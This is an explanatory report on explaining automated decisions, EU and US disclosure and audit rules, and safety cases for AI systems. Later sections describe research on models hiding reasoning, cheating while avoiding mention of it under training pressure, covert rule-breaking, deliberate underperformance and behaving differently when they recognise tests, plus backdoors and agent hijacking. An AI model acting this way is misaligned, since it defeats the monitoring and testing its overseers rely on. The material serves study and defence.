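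| The model's files and proof that this model makes the decisions | Plant a backdoor that inspection can't find |

The method in the fifth row is usually the best practical way to check for discrimination, because the auditor measures what happened to applicants without having to trust any explanation. It doesn't help an individual applicant much, since a gap between groups can't show why the lender refused her.

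### Honest mistakes

An honest lender's explanations can be wrong for the same reason as a dishonest one's. LIME and SHAP run both lenders' models on artificial records, some of them impossible, such as a 19-year-old who has lived somewhere for 30 years. Training has done little to determine a model's output for such records, so the output may be close to arbitrary, yet it still affects the attributions. More realistic records therefore help honest lenders too.

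Language models add another source of error because they can produce an explanation as fluently as any other text. Many now write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can influence the answer, but it may leave out other things that influenced the answer too. In the arithmetic example from Anthropic's circuit tracing, Claude started from the final number and wrote steps to fit it.

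In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints they use. They asked a model the same question with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that points to one of the options. If the hint changed the answer, the model must have used it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, mentioned the hint in 39% of these cases.

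*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the comparison and found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for the same model. It suggests three reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the supplier may have updated the model, and its automated judge accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgement. The rate depends heavily on how researchers set up the test, so figures from different studies don't give a firm a reliable comparison between two models. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers that the hint had changed.

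### Can written reasoning still be used for monitoring?

Monitorability is how well someone can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete. For the invoice agent, it would be enough if the reasoning usually mentioned an instruction found in an invoice before the agent acted on it, so that another program could hold the payment.

Those hint tests used a model from early 2025. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports that written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. A firm that relies on written reasoning should therefore test each new model, since a good result for the previous one may not apply.

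A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so on a long task it may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. A plan with many steps is therefore harder to leave out of the text than a simple hint. Checking the reasoning also takes little effort, and a statement such as "the invoice tells me to use a new account" gives the firm something specific to investigate.

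The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence. Suppose an improper hint changes 20 of every 100 decisions, and the reasoning mentions it in 15 of those 20. The hint then affected 5 of the 85 decisions with no mention, or 6%. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 39% of the affected decisions, about 12 of the remaining 92 would be affected, or 13%. Both figures are below the original 20%, but still too high to justify releasing a large payment without other checks. The firm should therefore never treat clean reasoning as approval, though it can stop a payment when the reasoning is suspicious.

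How developers train a model affects whether monitoring its reasoning continues to work. If they penalise reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model trained this way on programming tasks often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Many researchers therefore advise developers to score only a model's actions and answers. This reduces the pressure to hide cheating but doesn't remove it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and training that changes one can change the other. A firm that trains its own agent should follow the same rule, because feeding the monitor's alarms back into training may reduce the number of alarms without reducing fraud.

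### Tests for an explanation

The most direct test is to remove the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the lender sends letters to 200 refused applicants giving their debts as the reason. An auditor reruns each case with the debts of a similar applicant whom the lender accepted, and 120 refusals become approvals. The auditor also needs to compare this result with the effect of replacing other features. If replacing one that the letters never mention reverses 115 refusals, applicants learn almost nothing from the stated reason.

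A true reason can fail this test. If an applicant has high debts and many missed payments, and either is enough for a refusal, removing the debts changes nothing. The auditor should then remove both and restore each in turn. The replacement values should come from real people, because artificial inputs made LIME and SHAP easy to fool. With a language model, the auditor also has to run each version many times, as in the test of the suspicious invoice.

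Another test is to repeat the explanation on nearly identical cases. If two applicants differ by €10 of debt and their letters give different main reasons, at least one letter needs checking. The same applies if an invoice agent gives a different reason for a payment after only the invoice's layout changes. But a consistent explanation can still be false. In the COMPAS experiment, LIME wrongly named the same harmless feature for every defendant.

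The last test is to compare the explanation with records that the system didn't write. If the invoice agent's explanation is that it matched an invoice to order 1182, the firm can check the purchasing system's log to see whether the agent opened that order and what the amount was. If the explanation is that the supplier confirmed a new account by telephone, the firm can check the call records and ring the supplier. This catches invented facts, which rereading the agent's reasoning would not expose. It can't show that the agent paid because of the facts it cited, so for an important payment the firm should also run the case again without them.

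## What do the rules on explanation, records and audit require, and are they followed?

A refused applicant can't test the lender's explanation unless the lender tells her which data it used, and an auditor can't rerun her case without the lender's records. Lenders have little reason to disclose either voluntarily. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some disclosure, but they differ in what an explanation must contain and whether anyone checks it.

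### The refused phone contract

The leading European ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU Court of Justice (CJEU). A mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. Where the law allows such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

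The agency had only supplied a score, and the operator had refused the contract, but the court had already addressed this situation in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by not explaining enough. The agency gave her no more information, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, declined to act because it considered the existing information sufficient. CK sued again, and in 2022 the Vienna court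 asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

The CJEU ruled that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. The agency can't satisfy the law by describing how its scores generally work. It also has to explain why the good score it sent her differed from the bad one it used.

The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, so printing the credit model's three-weight formula in every refusal letter would not be enough. A company must still give an explanation when its model is complicated, the court held, so a lender that switches to a neural network keeps the same duty, despite the technical limits of explanations.

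The court said that an adequate explanation must let the person understand which of her data went into the decision. It added that the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could list missed payments, debts and years at address, and add one change that would have got the applicant her loan.

The list of inputs makes it harder to mislead an applicant with a convenient counterfactual, because the lender must also disclose the features that the counterfactual leaves out. But the applicant can't tell from the letter whether the list is complete.

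The Vienna court had also wanted to solve this problem. Its expert recommended that the agency disclose CK's data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also recommended disclosing a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let CK check whether people like her got similar scores. The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's list as a general standard, and disclosing other people's scores raises privacy problems.

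### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that any further explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when disclosure would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't permit such a blanket rule, because the interests in access and secrecy have to be weighed in each case.

A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides whether the person requesting it may see all, some or none of it. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. Even if none of the disputed material is disclosed, the company can't use secrecy to refuse all information.

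This gives a regulator or judge a chance to test the explanation, which CK can't do, by having an expert rerun the assessment with the model and her original data. The ruling doesn't require an authority to run such tests, though, and many complaints over small contracts won't justify the cost of an expert.

CK's case is a discouraging sign about compliance. She won a final decision in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her. One case can't show how often companies comply, but few people would spend that long on a dispute over a €10 contract.

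### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR lets a person ask about a decision after a company has made it. The EU AI Act also regulates how companies build and run systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes credit assessment, employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The invoice agent, which pays companies for goods, would probably not count as high-risk. Driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules.

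The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

| Article | Main requirement | What it means for the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Staff can trace a refusal and notice new risks |
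| 13, transparency | Deployers can interpret the output, with instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits | Credit officers know what a 31% score means and when to distrust it |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand, disregard, override and stop the system | An officer can reverse a refusal |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs suitably for its purpose and resists errors and attacks | The provider measures the error rate and protects against poisoned data and altered inputs |
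| 86, explanation | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision | The refused applicant can ask for reasons |

Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs but does not list every field. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after release and monitor its operation. A log could serve these purposes without chained hashes, which would reveal later edits.

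The minimum period for keeping logs is also short. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. In the earlier example, the auditor arrived in October to examine a refusal from March. If the lender had kept its logs for only six months, it would already have deleted the record.

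Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for reducing this bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how long an officer has for each file.

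The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require testing overseers with planted errors. A lender could therefore train its loan officers, give them an override button and document both without knowing whether they ever stop the system from wrongly refusing a loan.

Article 15 overlaps with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. The manufacturer still has to address accuracy separately.

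For most Annex III systems, the Act doesn't require an outside auditor to check any of this before release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the categories for which outside assessors can be designated, and biometric systems are the only Annex III use among them. A provider of credit software therefore assesses its own compliance, and authorities can ask for the evidence later.

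### The new dates, and the article that didn't move

That regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties a few days before they were due to begin. Lawmakers gave two reasons: the technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Articles 12 to 15 now apply as follows:

- from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as credit assessment
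- from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, this covers a whole type and model of system, so a provider can keep supplying new units of an unchanged design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare model like Amsterdam's could therefore run for almost four more years before it has to comply.

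The right to an explanation in Article 86 kept its original start date. The Omnibus changed the date for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without their own dates still start to apply on 2 August 2026. On the face of the text, people have had this right since that date.

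A lender could argue that no system listed in Annex III is legally high-risk yet. Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 identifies the systems by pointing to the list, and that lawmakers carefully postponed other provisions but not this one.

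The lender also argues that its model is exempt because it is old. The exemption for existing systems refers to the whole regulation, not just the postponed sections. Read literally, it would keep an unchanged credit model outside Article 86 even after December 2027. The preamble is mostly about costs to providers, which suggests that lawmakers weren't thinking about applicants' rights, but the exemption's wording is broad. A court may eventually have to settle both arguments.

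Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request, because it covers any solely automated processing of personal data that has a significant effect, even if the software isn't high-risk or isn't AI. The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so a fixed formula like Robodebt's might fall outside it.

A commentary from AlgoSoc, written shortly before the Act became law, questions the value of Article 86 if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argues that it can still be useful. Suppose a credit officer reads the model's score, interviews the applicant, studies her accounts and then refuses her. If the score was only one consideration among several, the decision may not be automated under the GDPR, even after SCHUFA. Article 86 can still apply, because the lender based the decision partly on the system's output.

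The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure or apply where EU law already provides the same right, and other laws can restrict it. It also entitles people only to the "main elements" of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. To do that, a refused borrower would need enough detail to spot a false record or a faulty rule.

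The package that contained the AI Omnibus also proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them as still under negotiation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

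The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored. It accepts more than one way to choose among them. The lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with those who only just passed. As with SHAP's baselines, the choice can change the answer. The averages here are invented:

| Factor | Refused applicant | All applicants | Added to z | Applicants who just passed | Added to z |
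|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | +0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Debts as a fraction of income | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Years at address | 2 | 7 | +0.5 | 4 | +0.2 |

The first method gives her missed payment as the main reason, and the second gives her debts. The second method doesn't list the missed payment, although she would have got the loan if she had paid on time. Both answers are true, and a lender can defend either.

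The commentary also says that a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it allows a notice to say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Such a notice would have hidden the mistyped weight in the credit model, because the woman with eight years at her address would probably have assumed that the lender wanted more. A counterfactual of the kind the CJEU described would have exposed the mistake.

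American applicants have one practical advantage. The lender must send them the notice even if they don't complain, while CK had to request her explanation and then sue for it.

### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, cover significant decisions about housing, education, employment and healthcare as well as lending. Companies must tell people before using the technology on them, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it produced its output about them. Companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

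The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. An officer who accepts whatever is on the screen after ten seconds wouldn't meet this test. The test is sensible, but companies initially apply it to themselves, and it is hard for outsiders to see what their staff actually do.

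California also lets companies leave trade secrets out of their explanations, without the automatic referral to a court or regulator that EU law requires. The state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, so the rules don't apply to much ordinary bank lending.

A broader law that Colorado passed in 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Deployers also had to assess their systems' effects, give reasons for adverse decisions and offer an appeal to a person where feasible. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 to allow time for further changes. The 2024 text may have changed since, so a company operating there would need to check the current statute.

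### What New York City's audit law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, instead requires companies to publish measurements of their systems. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

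The audit has to report the share of candidates that the tool selects in each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and in each combination of the two. The auditor divides each share by that of the most-selected category:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / highest selection rate

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. An invented tool that screens 100 people in each of four groups shows why the combinations matter:

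| | Selected men | Selected women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| White candidates | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 200 |
| Both | 70 of 200 | 60 of 200 | |

The tool selects Black women at half the rate of Black men or white women, but an audit that examined sex and race separately would not show this. The tool selects 35% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.86, and the ratio for Black and white candidates is also 0.86. Both ratios are above 0.8, which US employment agencies have long used as a rough warning level.

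Even a complete audit under Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether the tool finds people who can do the job. A program that chose candidates at random would still have impact ratios close to 1. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply, though it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

### Why few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search several hundred employers' websites for audits and notices. Only a small minority had posted an audit. The title refers to how hard this result is to interpret. An employer that hasn't posted an audit may be breaking the law, may not use an automated decision tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, and nobody can tell which from the website.

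The definition makes it easy for employers to claim that a tool isn't covered. A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters almost always follow a tool's ranking can claim that the ranking is just one consideration among several. To disprove this, an investigator would need to see how the recruiters work.

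Nearly all the audits the study found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The audited tools may have been reasonably unbiased, but employers with bad results also had the most reason to stop using a tool or to decide that the law didn't cover it. The published figures therefore can't show how biased hiring tools in the city are overall.

The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, mostly waited for complaints and received hardly any. When the Comptroller's auditors examined employers the agency had already looked at, they found many more possible violations than the agency had.

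Complaints are scarce because a candidate rejected by a tool sees only an ordinary rejection or gets no reply. If the employer also fails to post the notice, she has no way to know that a tool was involved, so enforcement that relies on complaints works poorly.

A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500, but each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of violations at the higher rate could cost an employer more than half a million dollars. The size of the fines is therefore not necessarily the main weakness, but the fines deter only employers who think the city will catch them.

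The EU will face a similar problem, because the AI Act also lets a provider conclude that a system used for an Annex III purpose isn't high-risk. But the provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The EU shortened the registration form in the Omnibus but kept the duty to register, and national authorities can ask for the provider's assessment. New York could require every employer that uses software to score or rank candidates, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a short statement. The city would then have a list of exemptions to check instead of having to infer them from missing audits.

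## How is the evidence assembled before a system is allowed to operate?

A company that has to show its system meets the AI Act or another rule may have thousands of test results, logs and signatures. Someone still has to explain why this evidence justifies accepting the system. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers give this explanation in an assurance case, which covers one system and one stated use. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

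*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is anything that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a mathematical proof. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two, often by dividing a large claim into smaller ones. Some methods add defeaters, which are recorded reasons why the argument might be wrong.

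### A small case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a developer wants approval for the neural network that finds pedestrians in a driverless car's camera images. The top claim is that in daylight, on dry city streets with a 50 km/h limit, the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop and misses at most 0.5% of them. The 0.5% figure is invented, and a real limit might be much stricter. The light, weather and speeds in the claim are part of the car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for.

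The developer divides the claim into three branches:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Outsiders can't change the detector or its data, or trick its camera | Signed weights; attempts to break into the image store; trials with stickers and printed patterns | The testers tried only twelve patterns |
| Algorithmic integrity | The car runs the approved network, which misses at most 0.5% of pedestrians | Attestation at start-up; results for 10,000 test pedestrians | Few test images show wheelchair users |
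| Explainability | After a miss, an investigator can find the cause | Saved images and software versions; reruns with one feature changed, such as glare | Reruns use an office computer, not the car's |

Explainability supports the top claim less directly than the others do. It lets the developer correct a fault before it causes another miss, but it doesn't itself help the system detect people.

A month later, the developer discovers that an intruder with a contractor's password has been able to edit the image store, so the security claim is false. Changing the password repairs that branch for the future, but the breach also undermines the evidence in the other two branches.

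The integrity branch relies on test images from the same store. If the detector missed 100 of the 10,000 test pedestrians, its miss rate was 1%, twice the limit. By deleting the images of 60 missed pedestrians before the test, the intruder could have left 40 misses among 9,940 pedestrians, a rate of 0.4%, and the detector would have appeared to pass. He could also have planted a backdoor in the training images, which an ordinary test wouldn't reveal.

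The explainability branch also uses saved images. If the intruder added glare to the images from a near miss, the investigator's rerun would correctly show that the detector finds the pedestrian once the glare is removed. She would then wrongly blame the fault on the sun.

Even if the developer finds no sign that the intruder did any of this, the test result is no longer good evidence until someone rules it out. A hash of the test images, given to an outside party beforehand, would show whether the images had changed. The training images need their own hash. The written case should state these dependencies, because a diagram with three separate branches makes the evidence look more independent than it is.

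*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track such dependencies. Each claim is linked to its evidence and to monitors that watch its assumptions. If a monitor detects a violation, or confidence in a claim falls below a set threshold, the software reopens the claim. Engineers then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide what to retest first based on cost and importance for safety. After the break-in, the detector's security claim would be invalid and the other two uncertain. The team has applied only the design stage, to an imaginary robot that inspects a nuclear store.

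### AMLAS, stage by stage

A developer also needs a method for producing the evidence in the first place. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published one for machine-learned components, known as AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which run alongside development:

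| Stage | What the team must produce | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | From 50 metres away, it finds people on or near a crossing |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they serve the original ones | Limits on misses and on errors in the box drawn around each person |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets and the results of checking them | Enough images of children, wheelchair users and people half hidden by parked cars |
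| 4. Learning | The trained model and the developers' own test results | A network that meets the limits on the developers' test images |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept apart from development | Miss rates by distance, light and type of pedestrian |
| 6. Deployment | The model installed in the full system, with test results | Trials with the car's own camera, computer and brakes |

At the end of each stage, the team writes the part of the argument that the stage's results support, and the six parts together form the component's safety case. The team may have to return to an earlier stage if the results are bad. For example, if the detector misses wheelchair users in stage 5, the developers may need to collect more images in stage 3.

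Much of the difficulty lies in stage 2, where engineers must translate a requirement about people on a road into one about a network's numerical outputs. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, "identify pedestrians" becomes a rule that the network's box around a person may be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that could contain the whole person. That rule covers only the box's size, so the team needs other rules for its position and for pedestrians the network misses.

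A requirement for a pedestrian detector has to limit the share of people it misses entirely, as well as the share of images in which it misses someone. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres. If a pedestrian comes into view at 50 metres, the detector has 27 metres, or about 1.9 seconds, in which to find her. At ten images a second, that gives it 19 images. If it missed one pedestrian in ten in each image, independently, it would almost never miss the same person in all 19. But a dark coat or an unusual posture may cause it to miss someone in every image, so a low miss rate per image can be misleading.

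Someone also has to decide how many misses are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving the limit from the performance of an existing system, from established standards, or from the views of experts and users. But Lee and colleagues point out that the existing system or human process was often never formally approved. Requiring the new system to be no worse is then a weak standard, as it would have been for Amsterdam's welfare model, because the caseworkers had biases of their own.

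The three data sets in stage 3 prevent developers from overestimating the network's performance. They train the network on one set and compare versions on another. If they try fifty versions and keep the one with the best score, some of its advantage is probably luck. They therefore reserve the third set for verification in stage 5, where it gives a fairer estimate.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete public example for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Following AMLAS produced 34 pieces of safety evidence for a single component that ran in a simulator under deliberately simple conditions. A car has many more components, and conditions on real streets are more complex.

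AMLAS leaves several gaps. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release, and takes the car's overall safety requirements as given. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that the work is mostly manual and that the method doesn't fully deal with systems that keep learning in use. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the requirements AMLAS sets for the model always concern performance and robustness. The developer has to look elsewhere for a method for the explainability branch and most of the security branch.

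### A combined framework in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a framework that covers all three branches and the people who use the system. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) groups its requirements under AI assurance, explainability, human oversight and ethics, and wants authorities to consider them together. The guidance in EASA's 2024 concept paper treats information security as a separate topic, alongside safety assessment, learning assurance, explainability and human factors.

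Inspectors can trace a line of conventional code back to the requirement it implements, but they can't do this with a neural network's weights. Under EASA's learning assurance process, they instead examine how the developer chose and labelled the data, trained the model and tested it on unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a camera system that helps pilots find the runway in haze. Under learning assurance, it would have to show that its training images represent the airports and weather where pilots will use the system. For explainability, it might display how certain the system is, in a form pilots can absorb during an approach. The human factors evidence would come from trials in which pilots have to notice a wrong answer and recover from it, because EASA stresses that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough. For security, the manufacturer would need to protect the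 training images and updates. If it couldn't, its other evidence would be open to the same doubts as the pedestrian detector's.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces.

EASA sorts systems into levels according to what is left for people to do. At Level 0, AI automates the handling of information without any link to decisions. It assists people at Level 1. At Level 2 it can make decisions or take actions automatically, under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention at the time. The rules for these levels are at different stages:

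| Document | Status in September 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Part-IS | In force | Information security in most aviation organisations, with or without AI |
| NPA 2025-07 | A proposal; comments closed in March | General AI requirements for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Further proposal | Still to come | How those requirements apply to each area of aviation |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

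Only the security rules are binding so far. According to Akyurek's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), they have applied since 16 October 2025 to airports and manufacturers, among others, and since 22 February 2026 to airlines, maintenance firms and air traffic services. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on its November 2025 proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had reported that the next proposal would follow in 2026. That proposal has to cover many areas, since EASA's terms of reference list rules on aircrew, air traffic control, air taxis and airports.

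The AI Act is also meant to apply to aircraft through these proposals. EASA wrote the November proposal in response to the section of the Act that contains Articles 12 to 15. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies to civil aviation and motor vehicles mostly through each industry's own laws. An approved European framework for aircraft would therefore not automatically cover the pedestrian detector.

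EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would also initially cap how critical an AI system's function may be, and would bar certified systems from learning in operation. Developers can retrain them offline and release the new version through a controlled change, so the evidence stays tied to the version in use. A firm with an invoice agent may lack that assurance because, as Lee and colleagues note, an outside supplier can update a language model without notice.

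In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. The draft also explores Level 3 operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The framework is therefore least developed for systems that act with no person present. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that people can override, before 2035. He put approvals for systems that nobody can override at 2050. EASA's own statements in that article do not include these dates.

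### Simulation and hired attackers

Test driving alone can't supply enough evidence about rare dangers, because it would take too many miles. In a simulator, a developer can simulate a child stepping out from behind a parked van a thousand times, changing only her speed or the colour of her coat. The simulator also records exactly where she was, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten values for each of four features, such as speed, distance, light and clothing, make 10,000 scenes, and eight features make 100 million. Developers therefore have to choose which scenes to simulate, and may leave out conditions they haven't thought of. Simulated images can also be easier or harder for a detector than real ones. To measure the difference, the developer can recreate some recorded drives in the simulator and check whether the detector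 misses the same people. Without this comparison, a low miss rate in simulation is weak evidence of a low miss rate on the road.

A red team is a group hired to attack a system before real attackers do. For the car, it might try printed patterns, lasers aimed at the camera, and a false software update. A single successful attack refutes a claim that none will work. If the attacks fail, how much that shows depends on the team's skill. CAISI found that better attacks hijacked the same agent far more often.

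Hiring two teams that don't communicate gives a rough idea of how much they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it may have found about half of all that exist:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 weaknesses, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, some are easier to find than others and both teams tend to find those, so more than 4 probably remain.

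If the red team's contract lets the developer decide which findings go into the assurance case, the team's work can make a weak system look well tested. The team should be free to enter its findings as defeaters, and it should attack the system again after each repair, because a repair may block only the exact attack in the report.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests are good evidence only if the system behaves the same way in use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A language model may learn during training to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and can then behave differently in them without anyone having programmed it to.

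In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, and trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

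But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased the suspicion expressed in this reasoning and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

Later models have made such testing harder. According to Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Apollo Research tested early versions and found no serious misbehaviour. But the model often mentioned that it was being tested, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

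An invented example shows how far test results can be out. Suppose an invoice agent makes an improper payment in 4% of cases that it takes to be real and in 0.2% of those it suspects are tests. It suspects a test in 70% of test cases and 5% of live ones:

rate in tests = 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.3%

rate in live use = 0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.8%

The firm would measure about a third of the real rate. It can narrow the gap by building tests from real invoices, with ordinary names, dates and clutter, and by mixing some of them into the agent's normal work. Counting only the runs in which the agent doesn't mention a test is less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

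Unlike the agent, the pedestrian detector cannot infer that it is being tested, although it may perform differently on simulated images. The assurance case for the agent should therefore rely more on limits that work whatever the model does, such as payment software that refuses unknown accounts. The firm can test those limits, and the results will not depend on whether the model detects the test.

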